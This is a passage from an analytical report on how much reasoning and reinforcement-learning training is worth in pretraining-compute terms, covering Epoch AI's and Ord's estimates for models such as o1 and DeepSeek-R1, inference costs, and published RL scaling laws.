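Researchers have a standard way to express an improvement that did not come from more pretraining. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's pretraining compute to match what a new technique achieves. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated it for early reasoning models as follows:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve to their pretraining compute and their scores on one benchmark.
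2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was probably built from, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Find the amount of pretraining compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the ordinary model's training compute.

In symbols:

compute-equivalent gain = C* ÷ C₀, where f(C*) = s

Here f is the fitted curve, s is the reasoning model's score, C₀ is the ordinary model's compute, and C* is the compute an ordinary model would need to reach score s.

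An invented example shows how the conversion behaves. Suppose the curve for some test is

f(C) = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(25 − log₁₀ C))

If an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 73%, which the curve reaches at 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is tenfold. A score of 88% would make the gain 100-fold, 95% about 880-fold, and 97% about 3,000-fold. Near the top of the curve, a two-point difference in score more than triples the estimate, so the method is only trustworthy for tests that neither model has nearly mastered.

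Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9 by comparing o1 with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the comparison with o1-preview and o3, and on two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) and OTIS Mock AIME (problems in the style of AIME). It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly a larger gain than the Transformer or mixture-of-experts designs gave, at least on these benchmarks.

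Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method "quite suspicious". Its pairing of reasoning models with non-reasoning ones is partly guesswork. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but never said that reasoning training was the only difference. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case some of the gain credited to reasoning came from a better starting model. Epoch AI also had few data points, and test questions may have leaked into training data.

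Better algorithms in the newer models of a family also push the estimate down. They make the fitted curve too steep, so it understates the extra compute needed to reach the reasoning model's score. Reasoning models also write far longer answers, so part of what the method counts as a training gain comes from the compute used to generate those answers.

A second estimate doesn't depend on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that the differences between them reproduce the scores as well as possible. Within a family of models trained in the same way, capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

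capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 and averaged 0.168.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, at 2.28. The gap of 0.51 corresponds to about 21 times as much compute, from e^(0.51 ÷ 0.168), or 13 to 70 times across the range of k (own calculation). The 21-fold estimate is above Epoch AI's central figure but inside its range. The 70-fold estimate comes from the Llama 3.1 models, whose low k Ho and colleagues could not explain and trusted least.

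### What the conversion gives for R1

Epoch AI did not attempt a figure for V3 and R1 because it had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. The two models are also hard to compare. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from an early version of R1, built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. V3's scores therefore already included some of the benefit of reasoning training, so the gap between V3 and R1 understates the full effect. R1's training also included a good deal of supervised fine-tuning, which may not count as reasoning training.

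The trend in other models still allows a rough estimate. By Denain's rule of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, R1's 12.4-point gain on GPQA Diamond corresponds to about 11 times V3's compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a broader comparison by applying the method of Ho and colleagues to newer data. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In the version that Epoch AI used in September 2026, V3 has 133.1 points and R1 has 139.7. Converted back to the scale of Ho and colleagues, the difference corresponds to 5 times V3's compute. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations, except for the first row.

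| Comparison | Basis | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| o1 over GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond, curve for GPT models | about 9 |
| o1 over GPT-4o | 38 benchmarks, slope from Llama models | 21 (13 to 70) |
| R1 over V3 | GPQA Diamond, slope from many models | 11 |
| R1 over V3 | Capabilities index, slope from Llama models | 5 (4 to 10) |

The figures for R1 are weaker because no DeepSeek family curve supports them. They still suggest that Epoch AI's factor of 10 is reasonable to try on R1.

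If R1's post-training was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, an analyst would place R1 at 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the curve instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴ and expect about 71% on GPQA Diamond, very close to the actual 71.5%. This case is hypothetical, and its estimates are this report's own calculations. To reach that score by pretraining alone, DeepSeek would have needed another 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each FLOP it actually spent after pretraining would therefore have produced the same gain as 900 to 2,700 pretraining FLOP. At V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, the additional pretraining would have cost about $48 million, compared with the $294,000 that DeepSeek declared for R1. A model of the same size would also have needed ten times as much text, or 148 trillion tokens.

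The close match on GPQA Diamond is only weak evidence for the method, because the factor of 10 came partly from that test. An analyst using the full range of factors from 1 to 100 would have predicted a score anywhere from 59% to 83%, which is from no better than V3 to well ahead of o1.

### The part users pay for

A compute-equivalent gain compares only training compute, but R1 also needs more compute every time someone uses it. Guo and colleagues found that R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on their 366 competition problems from 2024, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711 tokens. R1 used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 100 for 1 + 1 to fewer than 7,000 on the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

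In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the effects of better training and longer answers, using Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points lay roughly on a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly below the line. Ord attributes this gap, which is the gain at equal answer length, to reinforcement learning. The rest of the gain comes from answers up to 30 times as long.

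| Test | Gain at equal answer length, points | Gain from longer answers, points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and found that training and extended thinking contributed roughly equally to the gain. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and attributed any gain with thinking off to training. If the total gain is tenfold, an even split means a factor of about 3 from each (own calculation).

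The two analyses differ because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. Epoch AI attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to longer answers. Epoch AI also divides up a compute factor, whereas Ord divides up points on a test. Ord's analysis is better controlled. Its main weakness is that it relies on one pair of models, which may not be a true before-and-after pair, but if the newer model also had an improved base, the real training gain would be even smaller. Scores also can't rise in a straight line all the way to 100%, but Ord found that longer answers still account for most of the gain with an S-shaped curve.

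The older model could not have had most of the gain just by writing more, although Ord's table may suggest otherwise. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o 16 attempts at each competition problem and took the most common answer. This used about 11,400 tokens per problem (own calculation), more than R1 needed, but barely improved on GPT-4o's score of 24.7%, while R1 solved 61.8%. On the 2024 AIME, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to only 13.4%. Guo and colleagues explain that the attempts in a vote are independent, so no attempt can build on or correct another.

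Voting is a fairly crude way to use compute, and GPT-4o isn't R1's base model, so the same test on V3 would have been more informative. Still, the result suggests that the two parts of the gain multiply each other. Training that did not lengthen the answers would have brought a few points, and so would longer answers without the training. If so, there is no clear way to divide the credit between them. Ord's split is most useful for working out who pays, since DeepSeek paid for the training once and whoever runs the model pays for the longer answers each time.

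The total compute used to run R1 soon exceeds the compute used for its reinforcement learning. At R1's average length on the competition problems, one answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, counting 6 FLOP per active parameter per token to allow for attention. All the reinforcement learning behind R1, including R1-Zero's, took between 0.9 × 10²² and 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which equals the compute for 5 to 14 million such answers (own calculation).

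DeepSeek was soon generating that much text in a day. According to DeepSeek's service figures, republished by the vendor Atlas Cloud, V3 and R1 together generated 168 billion tokens for users in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, five weeks after R1's release. That would be enough for 19 million answers as long as R1's competition answers, though many of the real answers were shorter and some came from V3. The service used an average of 1,814 H800 chips. At that rate, it would use as many GPU-hours in less than three and a half days as the 147,000 that DeepSeek declared for R1's training (own calculation).

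Reaching the same score through more pretraining would also raise the compute needed to run the model, which a compute-equivalent gain also leaves out. If a developer split a tenfold increase in pretraining compute evenly between more parameters and more tokens, the model would have about three times as many active parameters, and each token it generated would take about three times the compute (own calculation). R1's answers are twelve times as long, so each would still take more compute than the larger model's, but closer to 4 times as much than 12.

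These costs also fall over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs but doubts that the added inference cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability generally falls five to ten times per year. The split between training and use therefore changes with the date. A later model may reach R1's score with shorter answers, and the gain that Ord's method credits to length in 2025 would then count as training.

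Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that o1 and R1 could make good use of longer reasoning only up to the lengths used in training. R1's developers could therefore report one score at a limit of 32,768 tokens and leave little out. Tillman believes that, within the past year, AI companies have begun to train models that keep improving well beyond the compute per task used in training, though perhaps only in some fields. If that is right, these models have no single score to compare with a pretraining curve, because their compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute the user allows for each task.

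### An error that depends on the task

The size of the error varies too much for analysts to correct their estimates with a single tenfold shift. That would have worked if reasoning training had multiplied every model's effective compute by ten on every test.

R1's results alone rule out a single correction factor. A factor of 10 fits GPQA Diamond almost exactly. R1 gained 41 points on the 2024 AIME, but no published slope converts that gain into pretraining compute. If AIME scores rose by 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, Denain's figure for MATH Level 5, the gain would correspond to about 240 times V3's compute (own hypothetical calculation). R1 scored nearly 3 points lower than V3 on IF-Eval and 4 points lower on the Chinese test of factual knowledge. More pretraining normally improves such scores, so any correction factor above 1 would have made these two predictions worse.

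Even within a single test, the gains differ by subject. Guo and colleagues break down results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, into 14 subjects. The table shows four of them, and the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| MMLU-Pro subject | V3, % | R1, % | Gain, points | Share of V3's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 65.0 | 81.1 | 16.1 | 46% |
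| Law | 55.1 | 66.7 | 11.6 | 26% |
| Mathematics | 84.2 | 93.5 | 9.3 | 59% |
| Biology | 88.1 | 90.7 | 2.6 | 22% |

Law gained more points than mathematics, but V3 had much more room to improve in law. The reinforcement learning was mostly about mathematics and code, and mathematics is well ahead in the share of errors removed. Guo and colleagues were surprised that long chains of thought helped with social sciences and humanities at all, and suggest that the model may simply understand the questions better.

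Epoch AI looked for the same kind of variation across models by comparing average scores on every benchmark in its collection that had results for both a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, had a compute-equivalent gain four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

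The tests with almost no improvement included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a creative-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur. Similarly, OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. On such tasks the compute-equivalent gain is close to 1, and the old estimate from pretraining compute was about right.

Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning probably tends to help where a program can check the answer, as it can for a mathematics problem but not for a short story. It is reluctant to rely on this tendency, and the exceptions justify its caution. Reasoning models did better on VPCT, a test of physical intuition that uses images, so images alone can't explain the poor result on GeoBench. On AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open questions, o1 and other reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5,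 an ordinary model known for its writing and probably trained with more compute. Companies have also put more effort into mathematics and programming than into photographs of roadsides, which may explain some of the difference.

An analyst can therefore guess the direction of the error before a model comes out, but not its size. The benchmarks may also make reasoning models look better than they are. Most consist of closed questions with checkable answers, because those are easy to score, and reasoning models do best on such questions.

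### A faster trend since 2024

The best models' scores over time show a break in trend soon after reasoning training arrived, as expected if this training raises scores with so little compute. The cause of the break is harder to establish than the break itself.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points per year since OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, had improved by 6 points per year. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at 6 points per year (own calculation).

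The same jump appears between V3 and R1. V3 was slightly below the trend for the best ordinary models when it came out in December 2024. R1, released 25 days later with the same base model, scored 6.6 points higher. The best ordinary models would have taken about 13 months to improve that much (own calculation). The 90% confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. For three of the measures, the capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times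 as steep. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. The result may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But an acceleration would also have been hard to detect, because the data included only about a year from before reasoning models.

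The timing is less clear than the two straight lines suggest. When Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the break from the data, they got April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with progress rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also put the break in April 2024, with a rise from about 8 to about 15 index points per year. These dates are probably too imprecise to rule out that reasoning models started the acceleration, because the frontier consists of a handful of models per year and a few points either way can move the date by months. The detection method of Ho and colleagues also reported an acceleration 38% of the time in artificial data that had none.

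Other changes besides reinforcement learning could also explain the gain. Epoch AI's April report points out that, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models write reasoning tokens, and spent more compute on each answer. Tillman attributes most of the gain to the longer reasoning. The comparison also has no control group after February 2025, because Epoch AI's September analysis counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The steeper line therefore also includes any improvement in pretraining since then.

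Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient have the same problem, because they count whatever compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. An older study of models from 2012 to 2023, which looked mainly at pretraining, found that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of about 3 per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the effects of post-training. It estimated a factor of 16 per year from the median of its trend lines and 60 from a weighted average. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 6 per year, with a range from 1 to 50.

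Some of the difference arises because MIRI tracked the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and such models can learn from stronger earlier models. But part of it is probably the same error as in the R1 prediction, on a larger scale. The scores in the newer data include the benefit of reasoning training and long answers, while the compute figures barely reflect that training and leave out the compute used to generate the answers.

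## How performance rises with more reinforcement-learning compute

Reinforcement-learning compute might predict a reasoning model's score if pretraining compute no longer does. OpenAI published the first well-known plot of scores against reinforcement-learning compute when it announced o1, and several groups have since looked for a formula that predicts the result of a training run before it finishes. The published formulas work well for language-model runs that last two or three times as long as the part used for fitting, but forecasters want to predict much further ahead.

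### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its two o1 charts, one for training and one for answering. It also did not define compute, so the training axis could show FLOP or chip time. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, many people were too excited about o1 because they misread such charts.

OpenAI showed a longer curve in its April 2025 livestream for o3, covering three tenfold increases in training compute for o1 and one more for o3. The presenters did not explain the chart further, so Epoch AI had to work out what the compute axis measured. The first point, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, scored about 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total compute, a model with so little would have solved hardly any problems, and OpenAI would have had no reason to train a series of o1 models with mostly unfinished pretraining.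 The axis therefore almost certainly shows reinforcement-learning compute alone.

### Two slopes

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord read the slopes off these charts. Using 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. The table compares these results with the o3 chart and R1-Zero's training run. The last column is this report's own calculation.

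| Curve | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, compute for answering | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |
| R1-Zero, training steps | 10,400-fold | 15.6% to 77.9% | 15.5 |

The R1-Zero row overstates the agreement with OpenAI's curves. It counts from the first training step, an arbitrary starting point, and uses steps instead of FLOP. Later steps took more compute because the answers were longer, so the slope against compute would be somewhat lower.

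Ord concludes that a given gain needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for reinforcement learning as for answering. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute for answering, or 10,000 times as much for training. The second figure is rounded up, since the measured slopes give 4,300 to 7,400 times (own calculation).

Other evidence fits the two-to-one ratio. OpenAI's charts of score against answer length show o3 matching o1 with about a third of the tokens, and o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. Ord takes this as a sign that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure, so the comparison isn't a separate test of the ratio. There is better evidence for how scores rise with the compute used to answer. Claude 3.7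 Sonnet on a mock AIME and several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles also climb from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute, though Ord notes that other combinations of model and test level off earlier or rise more slowly.

### From two slopes to a million-fold increase

Ord then asks how much reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. The estimate has three steps:

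1. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
2. Matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much compute for answering. Ord takes this figure from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does, so three of them become six, or a factor of 1,000,000.

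The second step relies on work that predates reasoning models, and the third step squares any error in it. If the true factor were 100 instead of 1,000, the answer would be 10,000 instead of 1 million. The third step also assumes an exact two-to-one ratio between the slopes. Using the slopes in the table instead lowers the answer to between 280,000 and 640,000 (own calculation).

The estimate also assumes that the slope on one mathematics exam, AIME, holds for general ability and continues for six tenfold increases in compute. It can't continue that far on AIME, because at 15.5 points per tenfold increase, o3's score would rise from 88% to 100% with only six times as much compute (own calculation). The slope would have to hold on harder tests, and Ord knows of no reinforcement-learning curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark.

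Ord's practical conclusion depends less on the exact figure. While reinforcement learning makes up a small part of total training compute, as it did for R1, multiplying it adds little to the total. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. Once it equals pretraining compute, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. After that, the total grows almost in proportion to reinforcement-learning compute. A million times Grok 4's training compute would take five data centres the size of xAI's for every chip Grok 4 used, and five years of the world's electricity.

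In October 2025, Ord expected room for one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute beyond GPT-5. A month later, the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. Progress since then is an imperfect test of the forecast, because Ord's estimate assumes that pretraining, algorithms and data stay fixed.

### Epoch AI's reply

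Epoch AI responded in February 2026 and accepted much of the argument. It agreed that when a model can already solve a task, giving it more compute to answer often seems more efficient than training it further. It also suggested that Ord may understate the returns to compute spent on answering, because the charts mostly leave out methods such as making many attempts and picking the best. However, it added that reinforcement learning also lets a model do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of compute for answering.

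Its first objection is that the data are thin. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts without numbered axes, and such trends often depend on details that only the developer knows. The missing numbers are less of a problem than they seem, because Ord's November paper reproduces a later version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, confirming that both span a factor of 100. The small number of points is still a problem, as is the reliance on one exam and one company.

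The second objection is that better algorithms could make the curve steeper. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the algorithm behind R1. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. Epoch AI thinks the methods have probably become much more efficient since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

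Epoch AI's remaining objection is that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly. However, measured costs may fall faster than real ones, because small models trained on larger models' output tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere.

Epoch AI's reply does not offer another slope, and Ord's remains the only published estimate for OpenAI's models. The reply does show that the slope is specific to a training method at a particular time. The experiment with the improved method raises a separate problem for Ord's extrapolation, because its curves stop rising.

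### A curve with a ceiling

That experiment comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by a team from Meta and several universities. The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, 2.7 times the hours DeepSeek declared for R1 (own calculation) and on much newer hardware. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the team gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held back from the training set, and it fitted this curve to the average score:

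R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R(C) is the score after compute C, which the team measures in GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the score climbs. Together with C_mid, it describes the efficiency of the run.

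For the longest run, the fit gave a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.70. With that B, the model has made 2% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid (own calculation), so almost all the improvement happens within a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3 is far more gradual. If it were part of an S-curve from 0% to 100%, its B would be about 0.33 (own calculation). The comparison is rough because the tests differ, the measures of compute may differ, and the OpenAI chart joins two models that may not share a base. Meta's team also trained on one fixed set of problems, while a company preparing a product can keep adding new ones.

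Because performance levels off at a ceiling instead of rising in a straight line, even a million-fold increase in compute cannot push the score past that ceiling. A developer who wants a better model then has to raise the ceiling itself. The table shows what the team found when it varied one choice at a time.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | Much higher | Passed the 8-billion model's score with a sixth of its compute |
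| Longer answers, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| CISPO, a different loss function | Much higher | Faster |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | From 52% to 61% | No clear gain |
| Updating the model while it is still writing answers | About the same | Much faster |
| More answers per question, with fewer questions | Little change | Little change |

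The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the ratio in the GRPO objective magnifies this mismatch. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer improves performance because it removes most of the mismatch.

The team combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Restoring the older loss function, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. The 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this second test, but still helped Scout.

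The two sets of tests appear to conflict over which choices change the ceiling. This is probably because several of the choices prevent the same kinds of instability, so adding any one to a fragile method helps a lot, while removing one from a robust method does little. The first set of runs was also short. The original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so the team inferred its ceiling from a run that never got close to it. The safest conclusions concern model size, answer length and batch size, because the team extended those runs and found that they followed the earlier fits.

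### How far the fits reach

A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run accurately predicted its course up to 100,000 hours. For Scout, a fit to 16,000 hours accurately predicted the curve up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another, and the team treats differences below 2 points as noise.

The choice of formula greatly affects the estimated ceiling, even at this distance. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, in which the gap to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor each time compute doubles. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours put the ceiling at 100%, although the real curve levelled off near 65%. Leaving out a few thousand more of the early hours lowered that estimate to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases.

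A developer can therefore stop a poor run early or compare two methods with half the compute. But these fits use scores on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks, so an accurate forecast of the held-out score does not guarantee an accurate forecast of benchmark scores.

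Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the fits on outside benchmarks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted the S-curve, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 steps. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

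Within the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A modest change in the training data therefore changed which formula worked. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well, but the forecasts for programming and planning were much less reliable. On some tasks outside mathematics, training lowered the score, so a rising curve could not describe the results.

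Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning shifts probability towards strategies that lead to correct answers. Either formula can approximate the resulting scores for a while, but the error grows as the square of the distance covered. It stays below 1% as long as the chance of choosing a sound strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. The proof needs strong simplifications, including a single training question, but it explains why a near-perfect fit to past steps is little evidence of how scores will change much later in training. The same caution applies to Meta's Muse Spark, a model from April 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported that the model's training scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps.

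### A law that includes pretraining

All these curves describe one starting model. To replace the pretraining curve, a formula would also have to predict how the curve changes when the starting model does. The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues provide such a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of chess puzzles the model solves in one attempt, and C_RL is its reinforcement-learning compute in FLOP. C_ref is a fixed reference point of 10²⁰ FLOP, at which the second term disappears. The formula then has two parts:

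- f(L) is the score at the reference point. It depends only on L, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. A lower loss gives a higher score.
- g(N, T) is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. It rises with the number of parameters N and, more strongly, with the number of pretraining tokens T.

Shen and colleagues fitted the formula to 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. Pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models' scores at the reference point almost perfectly. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens increased the gain from each later tenfold increase in reinforcement learning by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

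The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs were too short to show one. Shen and colleagues derived it from the S-curve by keeping only the nearly straight middle part. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained for long enough to start levelling off, and their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles. Models with better pretraining had higher ceilings. If language models behave the same way, a company that has exhausted the gains from reinforcement learning can get more by improving the base model.

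Shen and colleagues combined the formula with a standard one for pretraining loss, which let them predict the results of training plans without running them. They compared 400 ways of dividing each compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, for 13 model sizes and total budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was. Nearby splits do almost as well. These shares apply only when the model gets a single attempt per puzzle. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped much less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

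These are shares of FLOP. R1-Zero's chips did 7 to 17 times less arithmetic per hour than the chips in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. With the same gap in efficiency, reinforcement learning with a 28% share of the FLOP would take 73% to 87% of the GPU-hours (own hypothetical calculation), so a developer who wanted the best score for a fixed amount of money would give it a smaller share of the FLOP. The reinforcement-learning budget must also be divided among uses such as a larger model, more attempts per question and better feedback. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) studies this division while holding the budget roughly constant. It includes the compute used to score answers, since a model that checks each step of the reasoning can use a lot of compute.

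Applying the 28% to a model such as R1 would be a mistake. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining alone took 3,300 times as much compute as the largest budget in the search (own calculation), and the formula is already less accurate at the upper end of the range it covers. When Shen and colleagues left out all models of one size and predicted their scores from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. The result for the largest size is the most relevant here, because a forecaster would also want to predict a larger model from smaller ones.

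Chess also differs from language in ways that could change the numbers. The models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world, and every puzzle had one correct solution that software could check exactly. In chess pretraining, the loss fell much faster with additional data than it does for text. A technical flaw also left an adjustment for handling longer inputs inactive during fine-tuning, which hurt small models most and may have distorted the comparison between sizes. Shen and colleagues say their figures are not quantitative predictions for language models.

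In a check on mathematical text, lower pretraining loss again went with higher scores after reinforcement learning across 14 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. The check covered only one model size, so it could not show how the best split changes as models grow.

### A longer forecast, in games

The longest successful extrapolation comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. They derived formulas from small runs to predict the best model size, training settings and performance at larger budgets. They checked each prediction at 10 times the compute, then used the formulas to plan a run at 100 times the compute. That run used 10¹⁹ FLOP and set a record of 54.0% on Craftax.

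Much of this success came from changing the measure of performance. The average game score was hard to extrapolate because rewards in a game do not rise evenly with skill. Zheng and colleagues instead compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels, counted how often each agent scored higher, and converted the counts into Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times as much compute as another would outscore it on nearly 80% of levels (own calculation). Elo ratings may be easier to extrapolate partly because they have no upper limit, unlike exam percentages.

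Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every reinforcement-learning environment. In Craftax, the best model size grew overall with compute but shrank over part of the range. They connect this to ray interference, a known problem in which an agent's progress on one skill holds up its learning of another. A language model that trains on mathematics, programming and tool use at the same time might depart from its overall trend in a similar way during part of a run, and a curve fitted to that part would mispredict the rest.

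## Reinforcement-learning compute in later reasoning models

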